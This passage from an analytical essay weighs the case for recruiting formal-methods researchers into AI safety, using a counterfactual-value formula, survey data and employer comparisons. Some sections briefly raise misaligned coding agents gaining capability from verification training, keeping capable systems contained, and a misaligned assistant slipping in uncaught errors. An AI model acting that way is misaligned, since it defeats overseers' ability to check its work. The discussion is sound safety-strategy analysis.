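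He thinks an existing programme such as MATS could host the fellowship, but would prefer a separate one. MATS fellows spend 12 weeks at offices in Berkeley and London and can apply for another six to twelve months, a far larger commitment than eight hours a week. It is unclear how many MATS mentors, besides Jason Gross and Dvijotham, are looking for people with formal methods training.

Von Hippel also proposes competitions to make software harder to attack, engineers on loan to companies and cities, libraries of reusable specifications, and rewards for finding soundness bugs. He says he would love to run the bug rewards himself, so he is not neutral about them.

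### Why senior researchers are hard to win

Von Hippel expects it to be very hard to find someone quickly to lead a large programme. He thinks the most senior people in formal methods, such as Moshe Vardi, Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook, would be nearly impossible to hire at short notice. In his experience, people this senior are often sceptical about AI, and some worry about damaging their reputation with work that might turn out to be slop. In *How to solve secure program synthesis*, he describes the "old guard of academics" as completely at a loss over how to respond to AI that writes software so easily.

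Von Hippel would rather hire younger but established researchers, such as Talia Ringer and Adam Chlipala. Many of them are sceptical, and professors cannot simply drop their teaching. Those who have just started on the path to tenure would risk their chance of a permanent academic post. A doctoral student would be free sooner but would have less experience and fewer connections. Von Hippel suggests asking professors what it would take for them to say yes, then offering generous donations to their tenure committees or very good financial terms to the researchers themselves.

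Some people on his lists have a more encouraging public record. In December 2025, Fisher and Cook, who works at Amazon Web Services, explained how formal methods can protect infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks on *The Great Security Update* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Chlipala wrote his proposal for self-improving compilers without being hired to lead a programme. This doesn't directly contradict von Hippel, since a researcher can want proofs as a defence against AI and still distrust proofs written by AI.

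Fisher's case also suggests what might attract somebody so senior. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) describes her as an expert on programming languages who chaired computer science at Tufts University. She left to run ARIA, which is now turning Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), she said that her time at AT&T taught her to ask why research matters and what effect it has on the world. A charity might have found it impossible to hire her on short notice, but she did move to run a whole agency.

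None of the researchers von Hippel names seems to have said publicly that reputation or tenure keeps them out of AI safety. Few people would admit to either, so his account depends mainly on how well he knows them. He gives less weight to another obstacle, competition from start-ups, although he writes elsewhere that formal methods now attract tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital. An expert willing to leave a university can therefore choose a start-up over a charity, and may be able to do similar work there for more money.

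### Whether verified coding speeds up AI

A commenter on *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* asked von Hippel whether the effort might backfire, because making AI agents better at writing verified code may also make misaligned agents better programmers, and so more capable in general.

Von Hippel replied that this worried him too. His loose intuition was that AI would surpass people at software engineering within two years whatever he did, but he was unsure whether it would be any good at formal methods by then. He therefore preferred to advance formal methods, to give people some chance of controlling these systems with proofs. He added that he might be "disastrously wrong" and invited counterarguments.

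The way developers train models makes the objection stronger. A verifier can check with little compute whether a model's code meets a specification, and developers can use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. Von Hippel wants companies to build training tasks of this kind. Galois, a verification company, is developing a benchmark called Metron with input from the FMxAI community, and hopes it will influence what the leading AI laboratories optimise for. Fisher and Gopal Sarma have also argued for such tests and training tasks, to make the next models better at defending software, but the same training would also make models better at writing correct code for other purposes.

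Von Hippel's forecast about formal methods now looks too cautious, at least for the easier tools. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that language models' success rate at one kind of verification in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. If models are learning this anyway, recruits who help teach them are less needed but also do less harm.

Newcomers can contribute more to work on specifications, which the *VeriBench* results suggest are harder for the models. That work also has a dual use. One hackathon team had a model write and refine a specification before it wrote any code, and the share of hidden tests passed rose from 73.3% to 96.2%. This would help a misaligned agent as much as an honest one. "Hollow Proofs" would help such an agent much less, and a funder concerned about dual use could favour projects that test models or attack verifiers over those that make coding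 agents more capable.

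## What a recruit adds that would not have happened anyway

A rough formula can estimate the counterfactual value of a recruitment programme. It has to subtract the cost of recruitment, because experienced researchers who mentor newcomers have less time for research of their own:

net gain = *n* × *a* × *r* × (*s* − *o*) − *c*

- *n* is the number of recruits.
- *a* is the share of them who would not otherwise have joined AI safety.
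- *r* is the number of years they stay.
- *s* is the yearly value of their safety work, where 1 is a year of work by a typical safety researcher.
- *o* is the yearly safety value of what they would have done instead.
- *c* is the number of safety researcher-years that go into recruiting and supporting them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A programme recruits 20 verification specialists, who stay for three years. Each is worth 0.4 of a typical safety researcher, and their old work would have been worth 0.1. The programme costs five researcher-years. If three quarters of the recruits would not otherwise have come, the net gain in researcher-years is

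20 × 0.75 × 3 × (0.4 − 0.1) − 5 = +8.5

If only a quarter would not otherwise have come, it is

20 × 0.25 × 3 × (0.4 − 0.1) − 5 = −0.5

An observer would see the same 20 people doing the same work in both cases. The programme breaks even when *a* is about 0.28. Because *a*, *r* and (*s* − *o*) are multiplied together, cutting any one of them to a third cuts the product to a third.

The formula leaves out the benefit of recruiting people sooner than they would have joined anyway. The second case includes 15 such people. If the programme brings each one in six months sooner, it gains another 15 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.25 researcher-years and ends up slightly ahead.

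### How many would have come anyway

There is very little good evidence about *a*. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS and Apart Research, which co-hosts the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship. It found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Programmes that mention what would have happened anyway rely on asking their own participants.

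Survey answers on this question are hard to interpret. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 24% chose alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose alignment research with one. They could choose several answers, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have done alignment research anyway. In a later MATS survey, 78% of alumni said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but only 46% of alumni responded, and "possibly" is a weak word. Thomas-Walters gives more weight to another finding, that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have entered the field without the programme.

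80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* implies a much lower value of *a*. BlueDot Impact's introductory courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of these workers about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. In the example above, *a* = 0.1 would mean a loss of 3.2 researcher-years. But BlueDot has only seven staff, and a programme that takes little staff time can break even at a low *a*. If recruiting the 20 specialists took one researcher-year instead of five, the programme would break even at under 6%.

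Thomas-Walters proposes measuring the effect with a better method, regression discontinuity. Most programmes score their applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Someone just below it is probably about as able as someone just above, so a researcher can compare how many in each group work full time on AI safety 18 months later. Suppose 80% of those just above the cutoff do, compared with 50% of those just below. The programme then accounts for 30 of the 80 percentage points, which makes *a* about 0.38. This needs no new survey, because the scores already exist and most people's jobs are public. However, cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Someone whom MATS narrowly rejects may also get into another fellowship, so the comparison may understate the combined effect of fellowships.

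It also wouldn't settle whether somebody equally good would have filled the recruit's job. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this. If a recruit worth 0.4 takes a post from a runner-up worth 0.3, the employer gains only 0.1, no more than the recruit's old work was worth. The runner-up may or may not find other safety work. In the 2025 alumni survey that MATS (2026) analysed, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 21 with providing a mentor's reference and 30 with strengthening their CV, which mostly helps one candidate beat another.

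Established verification researchers probably have a higher *a* than the average fellow, because few of them were about to apply for a safety job. The example of the eight ARIA project leads only partly supports this, since half were already working on AI safety or on verifying systems that learn.

### What a place costs and how long people stay

According to Kidd, who was raising money for MATS, each additional fellow costs $40,800. The autumn 2026 programme offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026), or about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel.

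Twenty such places would cost $816,000. Assuming a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year to employ, the same money would pay for about four researcher-years. If each fellow also takes five hours of a mentor's time per week, mentoring adds 1,000 hours in total, or a little over half a working year. The invented figure of five researcher-years is about right for an intensive fellowship. Apart and Atlas's part-time fellowship should take far less money and safety researchers' time, since most of its fellows are unpaid and many of its mentors come from formal methods.

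Evidence on *r* is somewhat better. Kidd reports that 80% of people who took part in MATS before 2025 work on AI safety. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), doubts that fellowships as a whole do much better and suspects that short or remote ones do worse. In the alumni survey, the share is over 90% in most cohorts, but MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

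A recruit can also leave safety for work that makes AI more capable, and their later work may then count against the programme. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, MATS says it has eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

These figures count the people still in the field on a given date, not how many years they will stay. None separates out people with formal methods training, such as the ARIA professors who can easily return to their old subjects.

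### What the field is short of

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, with another 500 in areas such as policy. The figure for each organisation is what the post calls an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that the new version also raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the latest total might be 50–100% too low.

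The count is especially unhelpful for formal methods. It lists one full-time worker under "Provably safe AI", at ARIA, which by then had funded 22 theory projects. A verification professor who spends half the week on an ARIA grant isn't counted.

There seems to be no comparable census of formal methods researchers. The citation count by Gros and colleagues covered 1,550 papers from the four main programming-languages conferences over about eleven years, or roughly 140 a year. At three or four authors per paper, that suggests hundreds or low thousands of active researchers, leaving out specialist verification conferences and most of industry. So twenty recruits would be a noticeable number for either field.

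AI safety has plenty of newcomers in general. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the estimated size of the technical field a year earlier. At its earlier growth rate of about 21% a year, the field would add only about 130 jobs. Some fellows will do two fellowships or return to their studies, and the field may be growing faster now, but there can't be jobs for most of them.

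Senior people are scarce. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that even organisations with money often cannot take on juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few. These organisations instead hire people who need little supervision. More than ten hiring managers similarly told BlueDot Impact, for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, that they want people who can take responsibility for a piece of work and lead it.

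Nobody in these surveys seems to be asking for formal methods. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that leading organisations find it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. This is fairly weak evidence against a shortage of proof engineers, because an organisation that doesn't use proofs has no reason to advertise for someone who writes them.

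Security is a more promising route into AI safety. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI laboratory jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, and notes that very few programmes train people for such work. A researcher who has proved noninterference for ordinary software already has some of that training.

Experience of running a research group could matter as much. Safety organisations lack people who know how to plan projects and get others unstuck. A professor who has supervised a dozen doctoral students knows how to do both, even if they still have to learn which questions about AI are worth asking. Żurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. For a senior recruit, *s* may therefore depend less on proofs than on whether they are willing to supervise.

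### Other employers

Verification specialists have far more alternatives in 2026 than they had in 2015. Minsky (2026) announced in *Formal Methods and the Future of Programming* that the trading firm Jane Street was building a formal methods team in London and New York. He had told people for 25 years that the firm wasn't interested in formal methods.

Minsky had thought that proofs cost too much even for the firm's most critical software, but AI coding agents changed his mind. The agents help people write proofs, produce a lot of code that somebody has to check, and work better when they get precise feedback.

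Jane Street can also offer language designers willing users, which few charities or universities can. It controls its own programming language, OxCaml, and its programmers get angry when new type-system features arrive late. Most language designers struggle to persuade anyone to use their ideas, so for some of them this may be as attractive as the salary.

Other employers want similar people. The start-ups Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc build AI systems for writing machine-checked mathematics. Amazon has used formal methods on its cloud services for years.

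These jobs probably raise *a*. A proof engineer who might once have moved into AI safety without being recruited is now more likely to join a start-up, so a safety programme that attracts this person makes more difference to their career. But the programme will attract fewer people and spend more on each. Recruits will also keep getting better offers, so *r* is likely to fall. The organisations that BlueDot Impact spoke to mostly have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies.

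The effect on *o* depends on the employer. Making trading software more reliable does little for AI safety, although Minsky hopes to connect OxCaml with Lean, Dafny and Rocq, which could help others. An Amazon engineer who secures cloud systems may already be protecting AI companies that run on them. If that work is worth 0.3 a year, moving the engineer into safety work worth 0.4 adds only 0.1. Even if *a* is 0.75, the programme in the example would then lose half a researcher-year.

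For the start-ups, *o* could be positive or negative. Better automated provers make verification easier for everyone, including people trying to secure AI systems. They may also make AI more capable in general, which is why some people worry that verified coding is dual-use. With *o* at −0.1 and *a* at 0.75, the programme in the example would gain 17.5 researcher-years, 4.5 of them from keeping people out of harmful work.

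This last figure is probably too generous, because a start-up that loses one candidate usually hires another. A funder should count only the work that nobody else would do, whether useful or harmful. Candidates are harder to replace in a small field, but with so much money in formal methods, few of these posts will stay empty for long.

### When AI writes the proofs

Willison (2025) reported Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream use. If Kleppmann is right, a recruit's ability to find proofs will become less scarce, but many more projects will need someone to decide what to prove.

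Minsky's account of the present fits this fairly well. Models still need help with complex proofs. But he observes that programmers often know why a system works and have no idea how to express the reason in a form a proof assistant will accept. Models can now supply much of that know-how, which proof engineers used to spend years acquiring.

Andrew Dickson made a related point in his critique of guaranteed safe AI. He accepted that AI would help with proving, but argued that the hardest problems come earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. Nora Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI can help there too. For example, an assistant could suggest changes to a model of a power grid, or look for surprising consequences of the model so that engineers can see what they left out. She doesn't want to automate the whole job, because a mistaken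 or misaligned assistant could then introduce errors that nobody would catch. In both views, experts would still have to judge specifications.

How this affects *s* depends on what the recruit was good at. Suppose that of the 0.4 in the example, 0.3 comes from finding proofs and 0.1 from judging specifications. If AI takes over the proofs and nothing else changes, *s* falls to 0.1. That is no more than the recruit's old work was worth, so the programme loses all five researcher-years put into it. But if AI also lets each recruit judge specifications for five times as many projects, *s* rises to 0.5 and the programme gains 13 researcher-years. Reaching 0.5 requires enough safety projects with specifications worth judging, and there are not many yet.

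The MATS interviews offer some evidence that judgement is becoming more valuable. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and later have to rewrite it. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They were talking about ordinary code, but the VeriBench results suggest that proofs have the same problem.

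Judging specifications may also be hard to learn without writing proofs by hand. People who do this often discover that a specification is wrong when they can't complete the proof. Researchers who trained this way before AI took over the tedious parts may be unusually good at spotting errors, and newcomers may not get the same practice. This favours recruiting experienced verification researchers over teaching beginners to use proof assistants, though that could change within a few years if AI systems become good at judging specifications.

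### Less time to retrain

Under short timelines, meaning forecasts that very powerful AI is only a few years away, recruits who need long retraining add less. If AI will do most safety research better than people in three years, a recruit who needs two years to retrain has only one year left to contribute, so *r* falls from 3 to 1 and the programme in the example loses half a researcher-year. The true result is worse, because the 15 people who would not otherwise have come also give up two years of work. Each of those years is worth 0.1 researcher-years, for a total of three. Someone who can start after three months still has 2.75 years left, and with recruits like this the programme gains about 7.4 researcher-years.

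In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter who expected AI to surpass top experts in 2028 guessed that about half of those entering AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI at research. That commenter would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Another commenter disagreed, saying that many newcomers, even some university students, do useful work within a year. A third argued that most of the good that people do in AI safety comes from helping others understand the situation, and does not depend on research.

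Estimates of how long it takes to move into AI safety vary widely. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could give experienced professionals a reasonable grounding in the field. One commenter doubted this but could believe it for operations staff. The 13 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law and technology, and described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

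How much a verification researcher adds depends on the job. A type theorist could start work on a language for AI agents almost immediately, but would need much longer to retrain before studying how neural networks acquire their goals. The old advice to skip verification and work directly on alignment is therefore weaker if time is short, even if alignment is the more important problem. But AI tutors and coding agents may shorten retraining, which would partly restore the case for that advice.

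### Ammann's case for a portfolio

The formula assumes that a year of safety work is equally useful wherever it goes. Ammann rejects that assumption in her argument for guaranteed safe AI. She wants an "anytime" portfolio, her term for a collection of approaches that provides the best available protection whenever it is needed. She doesn't claim that her approach will definitely work or that it would solve the whole problem.

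She sees a role for it with AI systems more capable than those that could significantly help someone cause large-scale harm, but not yet able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She expects today's tests and training methods to be inadequate for these systems, and she wants to keep the systems contained while getting useful work out of them. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots. Even partial success could protect critical infrastructure. Rival companies or governments could also check a proof without having to trust each other.

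How much another approach adds depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the others. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. If they always fail together, the second adds nothing. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI made this point to Ammann by comparing safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes should not line up. A proof about software and a test of a model's behaviour seem likely to fail for different reasons, so when hundreds of people work on tests and very few on proofs, one more person on proofs could add more than the formula gives.

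This argument assumes that the approach works. A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that its advocates use well-understood, closed systems to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He would welcome better software security but didn't consider it an AI safety agenda in itself. Another commenter replied that AI companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so computer security and AI safety are inseparable. ARIA's later move into cybersecurity suggests that it had come to accept parts of both positions.

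The sceptics' most practical objection is that the money and mentors could do more good elsewhere. The point about money is weaker than it used to be. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* shows funding from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, rising from $400 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion in 2026. With Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic included, the total rises from about $490 million to $1.7 billion, though the bulletin may count some money twice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that much of the available money is unspent because too few people are evaluating projects, and that a new grant-maker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, but if it is even roughly right, spending $816,000 on 20 fellowship places would take little money from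 other projects, though the hours a grant-maker spends assessing an unfamiliar field may be a greater loss to them.

MATS had about 100 mentors and 120 places for 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, so a verification student who takes a place there displaces somebody else, possibly someone who needs less mentoring. A programme can avoid most of this displacement by recruiting verification professors to supervise the students. It would still need a few experienced safety researchers to help choose the projects, because a professor new to AI safety is unlikely to know which proofs would make an AI system safer.
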